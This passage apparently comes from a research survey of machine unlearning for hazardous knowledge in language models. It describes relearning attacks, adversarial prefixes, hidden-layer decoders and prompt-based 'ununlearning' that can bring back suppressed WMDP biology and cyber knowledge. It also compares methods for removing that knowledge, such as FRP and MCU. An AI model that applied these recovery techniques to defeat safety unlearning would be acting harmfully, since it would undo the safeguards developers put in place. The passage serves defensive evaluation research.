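Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. Their only set of fine-tuned facts was birthdays, which, unlike real history, are also random and unconnected to anything else the model knows. If they are right, benchmarks of fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, make removing hazardous knowledge look easier than it is.

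The test works for separate facts but not for abilities. Programming, for example, doesn't divide into independent pieces, so training on some of it would teach the rest. The test could also miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different way, because undoing the change for some facts would then not undo it for others.

### Answers in the hidden layers

Reading activations is a weak test partly because of the tools used to read them. Li and colleagues had found that a linear probe, a simple classifier attached to one layer, could not identify the right answers from an RMU model's activations. In their 2026 paper, Reisizadeh and colleagues replaced the classifier with a decoder that writes answers in free text. They trained one for each layer on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%.

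One question in their news experiment was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004. A decoder attached to layer 28, three layers before the end, gave the correct year, 2005.

They also explain mathematically how this can happen. Let $R$ be the activations just before the output. The model's last step computes a score for every token as $WR + b$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there is a direction $v$ for which $Wv$ has the same value $\lambda$ for every token. Adding $a$ units of $v$ to the activations changes the scores to

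$$W(R + a v) + b = WR + b + a\lambda\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Every score rises by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change at all. The activations could encode a forgotten answer in the size of $a$, and no test of the outputs would ever reveal it. This proves that outputs can be clean while activations are not. Whether that happens in a particular model is a question for experiments.

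On WMDP's biology questions, models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO revealed almost nothing in their free-text answers, but the decoders recovered a substantial amount from earlier layers. The methods rank differently on multiple-choice score and on leakage to the decoders. RMU had the best (lowest) multiple-choice score of the methods compared, 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but it leaked considerably more than they did.

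These decoders are trained on forgotten answers, and each is large, with a weight for every pairing of an activation with a token (more than 100 million in Zephyr-7B). Testing on held-out questions rules out simple memorisation, but related questions in the training data could still help. The 400 TOFU questions concern only 20 invented authors, so a decoder may learn about an author from one question and use it on another. Deeb and Roger's set of independent facts would be a stricter test of the same decoders.

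### Whether the size of the change predicts recovery

In experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, image classifiers generally resisted relearning better when their weights had moved further from those of the original model. A similar measure for language models would let testers avoid attacking every model, but a large change in weights can also mean that unlearning has badly damaged the model.

Xu and colleagues make that distinction by testing whether forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that performance on the retain set also collapses. They made Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, then trained it briefly on the forget set. A single unlearning request caused mild damage that was easy to reverse. For instance, gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs lowered accuracy on the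 forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and relearning raised it to about 77%.

A hundred requests in a row had much larger effects. The table gives results for plain gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set the size of each update. The last column shows how far the model's activations had moved from those of the original model before relearning.

| Learning rate | Forget, retain after unlearning | Forget, retain after relearning | Change in activations |
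|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9%, 65.5% | – | 0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.8%, 14.4% | 80.8%, 65.2% | 9.6 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.1%, 6.2% | 80.0%, 65.0% | 11.5 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0%, 0.0% | 2.1%, 1.8% | 133.2 |

At the middle learning rate, the model looked almost as damaged as at the highest, but relearning repaired it completely. Relearning used the forget set, so the recovery of that material is weak evidence that it had only been suppressed. The recovery on the retain set, from 6.2% to 65.0%, is more informative because that material was not in the relearning data. Some of the rise may reflect a general improvement on abstracts and code, but its size suggests that most of the knowledge had been intact. Quantisation and altered prompts did not revive collapsed models of this kind, which confirms that a gentler test's failure to recover knowledge is little evidence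 that the knowledge was removed.

Ideally, forgetting would be irreversible without being catastrophic. Xu and colleagues found one candidate, a version of gradient difference that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. It lowered forget accuracy to 37.8%, and training on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. But accuracy on retained material also fell by almost ten points. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is warranted because this attack used no forgotten texts. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

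Ataee and Triantafillou looked for a structural measure that would work on hazardous knowledge. For each weight $w_i$ and a collection of texts $C$, they calculate how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in that weight:

$$F_i(C; w) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x; w)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

They then compare these sensitivities before and after unlearning, using the size of the difference relative to the original:

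$$\text{shift}(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C; w^o) - F(C; w^u)\rVert}{\lVert F(C; w^o)\rVert}$$

A large shift on hazardous texts shows that unlearning changed how the model processes them, but not that the knowledge is gone. Researchers measured the shift in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after it had unlearned WMDP with each of 11 methods, then gave every version the same amount of relearning.

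| Group | Shift on hazardous texts | Shift on general texts | Accuracy recovered, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that barely changed | up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Three that collapsed | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Across the 11 versions, those with a larger shift on hazardous texts tended to show more recovery. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly, with a p-value of 0.030. A large structural change should therefore not be treated as proof of removal, and Ataee and Triantafillou also warn against that reading.

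The correlation is also less informative than it looks. The three versions that barely changed had lost almost no accuracy, so they had almost nothing to recover. The five in the middle group have nearly equal shifts, yet their recovery varies fivefold. RMU and its adaptive variant recovered most in that group, but they had also lost the most accuracy to begin with. The shift on general texts is more useful in practice because it separates models that resist relearning from models that are broken.

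### Could an attacker teach the model anyway?

One objection to relearning tests is that no unlearning method could pass them against an attacker with enough data and computing power, who could in principle teach a model dangerous biology from scratch. Łucki and colleagues accept that relearning is unavoidable, but reply that recovery was disproportionately fast.

The effort of restoring the knowledge to the unlearned model should be compared with the effort of teaching it to a model that never had it. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, an attacker would have to find the hazardous literature, judge which parts were sound and train on much of it. With the RMU model, training on ten texts about harmless biology restored most of the knowledge. The attacker needed no hazardous material and no expertise to select it. Removing a direction from the activations required no training, so the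 objection does not apply to that result.

The reply is weaker when the attack uses much of the material the model was meant to forget. Deeb and Roger's design gives the attacker four fifths of the facts, which is useful for measuring whether knowledge was removed but is an unlikely way to acquire a weapon. Unlearning barely delays an attacker who has the whole forget set, whether the knowledge was suppressed or removed.

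Nor has anyone in these experiments measured how quickly a model learns hazardous knowledge it never had. That would require a model trained on the same general biology but without the dangerous parts. A model that knows no biology would be the wrong reference, because it would learn slowly for reasons unrelated to unlearning. The ten-text result is lopsided enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but a method that took 5,000 hazardous documents to undo would be hard to judge without the right reference model.

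Removal may also be more than safety requires. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making knowledge very hard to reach could be enough. But they worry that testers have repeatedly overestimated how hard it is to reach, because testers can try only some of the possible attacks.

### API users and holders of open weights

How useful suppression is depends on who has access to the model's weights. Most people use the leading commercial models through an API, an interface that sends prompts to the company's servers and returns answers. They can't read or edit activations, change the weights' precision or freely train them. RMU was designed for this situation, and suppression may be a real obstacle for these users.

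Restricting users to an API isn't a complete defense. The prefixes that Łucki and colleagues found raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%. Any user could paste such a prefix into a prompt, although finding it required access to the weights, which API users lack. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data through the API. A company could screen that data for hazardous content, but it would have no reason to reject ten texts on ordinary biology.

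The company that runs the servers can also add guardrails that do not change the weights. According to *K-Bench* (2026), these guardrails may leave the underlying knowledge intact, but users of an API cannot switch them off.

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware and some skill can run every test in this section, and the developer can't withdraw the model if one of them recovers the hazardous knowledge. Some people may undo the unlearning by accident. Hobbyists routinely quantise open models to fit them on a home computer, and people usually adapt a model to a new job by training it further on harmless text.

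## Where the comparison between images and hazardous knowledge fails

Further training brings back forgotten material in both image classifiers and language models, so the comparison holds for that weakness. Other image results depend more on four features of the task that hazardous knowledge does not share. Researchers who delete training images usually have an exact list of them, and the remaining images teach the network most of the same skills. They can also retrain the network without those images within hours to see what complete forgetting looks like, and they count a method as successful if its result matches the retrained network.

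### Matching a retrained model or staying below a limit

For privacy, an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a retrained one. For safety, its ability to help with an attack should be low, whatever a retrained model could do. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, test models that take both pictures and text, and they define forgetting by a fixed limit. Let $s(w)$ be a model's score on questions about the target knowledge and τ the limit. Forgetting succeeds if

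$$s(w^u) < \tau$$

This condition does not involve a retrained model, and a model can fall far below τ without penalty. Image research has a precedent in work on removing harmful biases, where Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on the forget set. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* sets the same target for bias removal, as long as the test error stays low. For privacy, its target is for losses on the forgotten images to be distributed like losses on similar test images.

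A model can fail the privacy test and still be safe. Suppose a developer unlearns a passage on producing a toxin. Models that never trained on the passage have an average loss of 3 per token, or a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token. The unlearned model's loss is 9, or a probability of about 0.01%. A per-example attack such as U-LiRA would easily distinguish this model from the others, so the unlearning fails as a privacy measure. It may still work as a safety measure, because a model that gives the correct tokens such low probabilities will hardly ever write the passage. However, the high loss applies only to that wording, and the model may still explain the method in other words.

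An abnormally high loss could also help an attacker a little. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that rejects a request for a particular chemical recipe can reveal which recipes are useful for causing harm. Someone who can read a model's probabilities might likewise run candidate texts through it and pick out those it gives abnormally low probabilities, but they must already have the texts.

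The reverse case is a retrained model that is private but unsafe. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but did include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. The model still draws something close to the character when asked for "Mickey Mouse". The paper argues that the same can happen with chemistry, because a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. A model retrained without any text about those molecules would meet the privacy definition perfectly, with ε and δ both zero, and might still give a dangerous answer.

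Dehghani and colleagues' attack, which uses no images, reached 32.7% accuracy on a class that the retrained network had never learned. They subtracted the retrained network's score before judging an unlearning method, which is correct for finding out whether the method removed what the images taught. But if the class stood for a weapon, recovering 32.7% accuracy would itself be dangerous, and the subtraction would hide it. A safety evaluation therefore needs both the recovered score and the excess over a retrained model.

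The privacy findings about weak attacks also apply only partly to hazardous knowledge. The gap between population and per-example attacks is a good reason to distrust average scores, but its size is no evidence of how much hazardous knowledge a language model has kept.

SCRUB+R reverses over-unlearning to protect privacy, but a developer removing hazardous knowledge would usually want to keep the extra forgetting. However, the extra forgetting often damages knowledge that should stay, which is a failure under either goal.

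### A complete list and a sample

The forget set for hazardous knowledge is also incomplete, unlike the list of images in a deletion request. Research on bad training data has examined a similar problem, which Goel and others named corrective unlearning. An engineer discovers that somebody has mislabelled or poisoned part of the training set but identifies only some of the bad examples. Let $D_m$ be all the bad examples and $D_f$ the ones the engineer has found. The share found is

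$$\gamma = \frac{|D_f|}{|D_m|}$$

If the engineer has found only 60% of the bad data (γ = 0.6), retraining without it still trains the model on the other 40%. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that such retraining did not restore accuracy on the affected kind of input unless the engineer had found nearly all the bad examples. One existing method, SSD, did counteract a particular kind of poisoning when given only a partial list of the bad examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) concludes that a model retrained in the ordinary way is not the gold standard here, since the retain set may still contain undetected bad data.

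Even exact unlearning of WMDP's biology papers would leave in place what the model learned about the same pathogens from other training data. A useful method would have to remove hazardous knowledge from those other sources too, without removing harmless biology.

Peleg and colleagues call this an asymmetric generalisation problem. There are few facts to forget, but the model must forget them however it is asked, including in questions that reach them through other facts. The knowledge to keep is everything else in the model, and no retain set, the examples of what to keep, can list it all. Only these examples show an unlearning method where forgetting should stop, so in practice the retain set determines what the model forgets.

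One experiment measured how much a narrow evaluation misses, using the Llama models that had unlearned the *Challenger* disaster with the smaller training set. The narrow test had only direct questions, while the full test, SUITE's usual one, also had reverse and indirect questions. The last column gives the share of correct answers to questions about the shuttle but not the disaster, such as what year it first flew.

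| Method | Still known, narrow test | Still known, full test | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 16% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% |

RMU, NPO and PDU look successful on the narrow test but almost completely unsuccessful on the full one. The RMU result is the most convincing because, unlike the other two, it did not depend mainly on reverse questions, which are easier to guess. Each of the 25 facts is worth four percentage points.

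The methods removed too much knowledge as well as too little. All of them badly damaged the model's knowledge of the shuttle's other flights, which the retain set didn't cover. Gradient difference also cut the model's accuracy from 36% to 6% on questions that shared only their form with the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. The narrow test also measured retention on questions that had been used in training. NPO scored 76.5% on those questions, compared with 27.7% for the original model, but on new questions about equally close subjects it scored 20.8%, compared with 36.0% for the original.

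Better examples of what to keep repaired much of this damage. After training on the full SUITE data and unlearning four topics in turn, JensUn++ still answered 38.7% of the questions closest to the forgotten topics, compared with 44% before unlearning. Forgetting also extended to kinds of question absent from the training data. Adding questions in French and Spanish, role-playing and other jailbreaks revealed at most two percentage points more of the facts, whichever method was used. A developer can therefore teach a model fairly exactly what to forget about a historical event and what to keep. Doing the same for virology would require someone to decide whether to keep or remove each of thousands of related facts.

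Chew and colleagues found a similar failure to generalise between pictures and words. Their benchmark, GEMMU, keeps the test questions separate from those used for unlearning, for both forgotten and retained concepts. Before unlearning, the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model correctly answered about three quarters of the classification questions about the concepts to be forgotten, whether the question named the concept or showed a picture of it. After unlearning with RMU, it answered correctly 4.5% of the time with a picture and 74.1% of the time with words alone. Most evaluations of such models would not have tested this properly, because they measure forgetting on the same examples used for unlearning. Chew and colleagues accept that this may be adequate for an exact string, such as a credit card number, but it is not enough for a concept, which can appear in endlessly many forms.

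The accuracy figures from image work mostly come from tasks where the examples to be forgotten are all listed. When SCRUB lowers accuracy on 500 listed photographs, the task is to forget those 500, so testing on them is right. The same figure doesn't show whether SCRUB could make a model forget a whole subject when given only a sample of it.

### Dangerous answers from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a fact or pattern, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model that has unlearned a particular software exploit might work it out again from basic programming concepts. A model that has unlearned one way to make a chemical might propose another that uses different materials and is possibly harder to detect. They present these as open problems and don't measure how often such cases occur.

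Shumailov and colleagues explain the same idea with animals. Suppose a model defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then describe an animal as a big, striped cat and ask about it, and the model will reason about tigers.

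They call this ununlearning. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in the prompt without any change to its weights. Let $f(x; w)$ be the answer to a question $x$ from a model with weights $w$, and let $c$ be a text placed before the question. Ununlearning has succeeded if

$$f(c + x;\, w^u) \approx f(x;\, w^o)$$

With the extra text, the unlearned model answers about as well as the original did without it. This can happen even after exact unlearning, when the weights may contain no trace of the forgotten subject. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent certain answers will also need to filter prompts and outputs.

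The paper by Shumailov and colleagues argues from illustrations, without an experiment, so how much text an attacker would need is uncertain. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger, but describing a pathogen might take a stack of research papers. A person who can find and choose the right papers has already done some of the work that unlearning was supposed to make harder. This objection is weaker for a model that can search the web, because it could fetch the missing text itself. Shumailov and colleagues count documents that a model can retrieve as part of its knowledge.

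Having a document also doesn't mean a person can use it. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but can't follow it, and a model that explains the difficult steps using only general chemistry. In another of their examples, the user lacks only the details of a single reaction, which are harmless in themselves. Unlearning the recipe wouldn't stop the model from helping in either case. They note that the usual multiple-choice tests, including WMDP, don't allow for this kind of open-ended reasoning. A better test would give the unlearned model a hazardous document and measure how much the model's explanations help a user.

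Removing more of the underlying science would reduce this risk, but it would also hinder legitimate users. People who repair software vulnerabilities need detailed information about them, and Barez and colleagues suggest that access might have to depend on who is asking. They also warn that a model without knowledge of a type of vulnerability may write code that contains it, and that a model without knowledge of a danger may be worse at recognising a dangerous request.

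Forgotten and retained material also overlap in image work, and Zhao and colleagues found that this made unlearning harder. But in that work, researchers can use a network retrained without the forgotten images as the standard for what should remain. With dual-use knowledge, somebody has to choose how much useful biology to give up for a given reduction in risk, because a retrained model can't determine the right tradeoff.

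Some image networks forgot their images with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere, but this result is weaker evidence for language models because hazardous knowledge overlaps with harmless knowledge. A random tenth of CIFAR-100 teaches a network little that the other nine tenths don't, so a network can forget it with little damage. The overlap also limits what recovery tests on classifiers can show, because nobody can explain a forgotten class to a classifier in a prompt. A method could resist every attack on a classifier's features and weights and still do nothing to prevent ununlearning, in which a prompt reintroduces forgotten knowledge to a language model.

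### Substitutes for a retrained frontier model

Developers of leading language models seldom have a retrained model, even for questions on which one would be informative. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost over $100 million to train. The NeurIPS competition used 512 retrained classifiers to score its entries, and 512 models at that price would cost more than $50 billion. Before retraining, the developer must also decide which documents to leave out, and Bogen and colleagues point out that any such boundary is partly arbitrary. A reference model trained without papers on one toxin would be very different from one trained without any chemistry.

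The most common substitute is knowledge added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU. Comparing the unlearned model with one that never learned the added facts is exact and takes little compute, but the results may be unrepresentative. *PULSE* (2025) notes that TOFU, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench test only knowledge from fine-tuning, although knowledge from pretraining may be harder or easier to unlearn.

Chew and colleagues compared the unlearning of real and invented items using two matched pairs of forget sets, one of faces and one of landmarks. They planted the invented items by fine-tuning, then unlearned every set using NPO with the same settings. In both models they tested, performance on the planted items collapsed within the first pass over the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues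 found that even the ranking of unlearning methods can depend on where the knowledge came from.

Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A developer can undo planted knowledge by returning to the weights from before the fine-tuning, which costs nothing in other knowledge. No such earlier copy exists for something learned in pretraining. Let $\gamma_s = s(w^o) - \tau$ be the drop in the target score that the developer needs, and let the retention cost be the accompanying drop in the score on other concepts. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

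$$\text{retention cost} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma_s^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma_s}{K} > 0$$

where $K$, μ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. It is easy to see how a bound of this form can arise. Suppose the target score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance that the weights move. Lowering it by $\gamma_s$ then means moving them at least $\gamma_s/K$. If moving the weights a distance $d$ always lowers the other score by at least $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon_0 d$, putting $d = \gamma_s/K$ into that expression gives the bound, which is positive once $\gamma_s$ exceeds $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$.

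This derivation assumes that moving the weights far enough in any direction does harm, which is close to assuming that the target is entangled with other knowledge. A network with billions of weights may have directions in which the harm is very small, and AlphaEdit is designed to find them. The proposition makes the intuition about entanglement precise, but the experiments are better evidence that pretraining makes unlearning harder.

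Planted facts might be a better substitute for hazardous knowledge if researchers planted them differently. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) argues that how the training data present a fact may strongly affect how hard it is to unlearn. A fact that appears in many documents and bears on other facts should resemble ordinary knowledge more closely than a random birthday does. For now, planted knowledge is more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a method leaves most of an invented biography in the weights, there is little reason to expect it to remove knowledge of virology, but removing the biography is only weak evidence that it could.

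The other substitute is a pair of small language models trained from scratch, one on the full pretraining data and one on the same data with the hazardous texts filtered out. The second model would provide the reference that relearning tests on WMDP lack.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, used a retrained model as a reference to test unlearning in models that generate images. Their method reduces the loss on retained images while keeping each update nearly at right angles to the direction that would improve performance on the forget set. They compared how fast the unlearned model and one retrained on the retained images alone learned the forgotten class. With handwritten digits, the unlearned model learned more slowly, which suggests that the method had removed the information. With photographs of celebrities, it learned faster, so some of the information must have remained. The relearning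 speeds would have been hard to interpret without the retrained model.

Small models are imperfect stand-ins for frontier models. If a small model trained on the hazardous texts still scores near 25% on WMDP, there is almost nothing to unlearn. A larger model is also likely to be better at drawing conclusions from permitted knowledge, so a frontier model could exceed τ even if a small model trained on the same filtered data stayed below it. Settings that work on a small network may fail on a larger one, as they did when Siddiqui and colleagues moved Weight Dist Reg from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34.

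### Whether image benchmarks are still worth using

Image benchmarks are most useful for checking whether tests of unlearning work. When a classifier recovered the aeroplanes it had unlearned with SCRUB, this was strong evidence of suppression only because a retrained network showed no such recovery. Hayes and colleagues could repeat one unlearning run 100 times to measure how often their attack missed the image by chance. Nobody can run either check on a frontier language model. On small classifiers, an evaluator can find out in days whether a new attack detects leftover information or creates it.

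Image results are also relevant because deleting listed photographs from a small network is in most respects easier than removing knowledge of pathogens from a language model. If a method leaves the photographs recoverable, there is little reason to expect it to remove the knowledge. Image methods also sometimes transfer to language models. In Chew and colleagues' comparison of nine methods, SCRUB, which was built for classifiers, had the best balance of forgetting and retention on one of the two models and came fourth on the other. But a method may do badly on images for reasons that don't matter for language models. TAR was designed for language models, so its failure to add resistance on CIFAR-10 is only modest evidence against it.

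Image benchmarks can reward the wrong result for hazardous knowledge. In Cadet and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, the retrained network classifies 55% of the forgotten images correctly. A method that lowered this to 5% and left all other accuracy exactly as in the retrained network would have a retention deviation of |5/55 − 1|, or about 0.91. Lower scores are better, and the original network, which has forgotten nothing, scores 0.85. The benchmark would therefore rank this method below doing nothing, although a developer trying to eliminate an ability would consider it close to ideal. Researchers who tune their methods on such a benchmark move them away from what safety requires.

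This objection applies to how image benchmarks are scored, not to their use of images. A benchmark could give an unlearning method 100 of a class's 500 images, test it on the other 400, and require accuracy below a fixed limit, with a retrained network as an additional control. That would take few resources and would reproduce both the incomplete forget set and the safety goal, but it couldn't test what happens when a user pastes the missing knowledge into a prompt.

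## Methods meant to remove knowledge from the weights

Shankar and colleagues reviewed three families of unlearning methods for language models and concluded that none produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They also regard such strict forgetting as the minimum useful defence for hazardous knowledge.

Some newer methods aim more directly at removal. They select which weights to change, train against simulated fine-tuning attacks, train a new model to copy an unlearned one, or keep hazardous texts out of the training data. A relearning test is the best check on each of them, but the computation they require also matters, as does any loss of general ability, since a ruined model resists relearning too.

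### Which weights change

Image classifiers whose weights had moved further from their original values generally resisted relearning better. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for language models and found that distance was a poor predictor of resistance to relearning.

They made Llama models with one and three billion parameters unlearn TOFU's invented authors, then attacked each unlearned model with one pass of fine-tuning on the retain set, the forget set or both. To measure what came back, they used extraction strength. Let $|y|$ be the number of tokens in a forgotten answer and $k$ the smallest number of them that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. Then

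$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

If a model can finish a twenty-token answer after the first five tokens, its extraction strength on that answer is 0.75.

In the larger Llama, NPO and RMU had moved the weights almost equally far, by 1.51 and 1.49. The attack on both sets then raised extraction strength by 0.20 for NPO and 0.70 for RMU. Selective Pruning, an older method that sets chosen weights to zero, had moved the weights 127 times as far as NPO had, yet extraction strength still rose by 0.26. Across 30 models that had not collapsed, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. The other measure from classifiers, a barrier between the original and unlearned weights, was even less useful because it was zero for every model that had not collapsed, except those made with Selective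 Pruning.

Chen and colleagues propose looking at which weights changed. Let $w_{ij}$ be an original weight that multiplies input $j$ of a layer, and let $a_j^f$ and $a_j^r$ be the typical size of that input on forget texts and retain texts. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they score each weight's importance to the two kinds of text as

$$F_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\frac{a_j^f}{a_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\frac{a_j^r}{a_j^f}$$

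With $D$ for the squared change in each weight, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have no nonzero positions in common. Suppose two weights are the same size. The first has an input of 4 on forget texts and 1 on retain texts, and the second has an input of 1 on forget texts and 4 on retain texts. If unlearning changes only the first weight, FRAG is about 0.94. If it changes both equally, FRAG is 0, however large the change.

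The measure relies on the fact that training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If that input is near zero on ordinary text, fine-tuning on ordinary text hardly moves the weight, so the unlearning survives. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has forgotten texts, because these activate the same inputs again. Chen and colleagues therefore judged FRAG by the attack that fine-tunes on both kinds of text. FRAG's correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without the models made with their own method. The correlation for distance was −0.10.

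FRAG mostly separates methods that change a few chosen weights from methods that change nearly all of them. It is unreliable for comparing methods in the second group, since RMU scores higher than NPO on both Llama models although RMU recovered far more. The result also depends on the formula for importance. When Chen and colleagues replaced that formula with Fisher information, a common measure based on squared gradients, the correlation on the smaller model changed from −0.92 to +0.57, so higher scores went with more recovery.

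### Pruning and the choice of attack

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP). It ranks weights by how much more they matter to forget texts than to retain texts, ranking large ones higher, and sets the top few percent to zero. It needs no gradient training, so it takes little computation, but it reduces general performance. On the smaller Llama, pruning 3% of the MLP weights lowered a combined score for retained abilities to 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the retrained model. When they compared RMU and FRP models with similar scores, recovery was 1.9 to 4.9 times as large for RMU.

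Chen and colleagues also attacked the retrained model as a reference. The table shows extraction strength on the smaller Llama under several attacks. Except where noted, each attack used one pass, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and AdamW as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

| Attack | Retrained | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
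| Retain set | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forget set | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Both sets | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Both sets, ten passes | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |
| Both sets, SGD, rate $10^{-4}$ | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Both sets, Adagrad, rate $10^{-4}$ | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |

Attacking RMU with either set alone recovered almost nothing, but using both raised extraction strength to 0.461. The length of the attack may be part of the reason, since a pass over the forget set alone takes only about 50 steps. The optimiser mattered just as much. SGD, which applies the gradients with no further adjustment, recovered nothing from any model. Adagrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, recovered a great deal from RMU, so an attack that fails against every method doesn't show that any of them is robust.

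FRP held up best of the three unlearning methods whenever an attack worked, but it didn't match the retrained model. The difference in extraction strength between FRP and the retrained model was 0.05 after one pass over both sets and 0.39 after ten. FRP therefore slows relearning, but relearning is still faster than learning from scratch.

The evidence on hazardous knowledge is less favourable. FRP lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%. An attack that trained the model on retained text left its accuracy at 41.7%, whereas the same attack raised the accuracy of the model treated with RMU from 47.9% to 55.2%. But 41.7% is well above guessing, and FRP also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

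One result in the same experiment favours distance over FRAG. Gradient difference moved Qwen's weights further than any other method and had the lowest FRAG score. It reduced cybersecurity accuracy to 24.5%, and the attack raised accuracy only to 27.5%. Chen and colleagues class this model as degenerate and exclude it from their ranking, although its MMLU score of 72.6% was higher than FRP's.

The distance a model's weights move can mislead on its own. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen's weights, they moved nearly as far as they had under FRP, and the model showed no recovery after the attack. It had no lost knowledge to recover, since it still answered 56.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly.

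### Minor components of the activations

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also argue that where a change is made matters more than how large it is, but they look at activations instead of weights. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama varied most across tokens as it processed the forget set. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components share the rest.

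Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The changes to minor components were more durable. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training in which the share of a change that relearning reverses along component $k$ is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose relearning reverses 90% of the change to a dominant component in 100 steps. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it would reverse only about 2% in the same time and would need 10,000 steps to reach 90%. The formula assumes that the model's activations respond almost linearly to small changes in the weights, which may not hold in a long attack.

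Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation and the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, which steers training towards the minor ones. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of certain layers away from its original direction. They also tested Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant components from the gradients.

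For the attack, Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's design, which trains the model on four fifths of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. The table shows accuracy on WMDP before and after this attack, and the MMLU score after unlearning biology.

| Method | Cyber, before | Cyber, after | Biology, before | Biology, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
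| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

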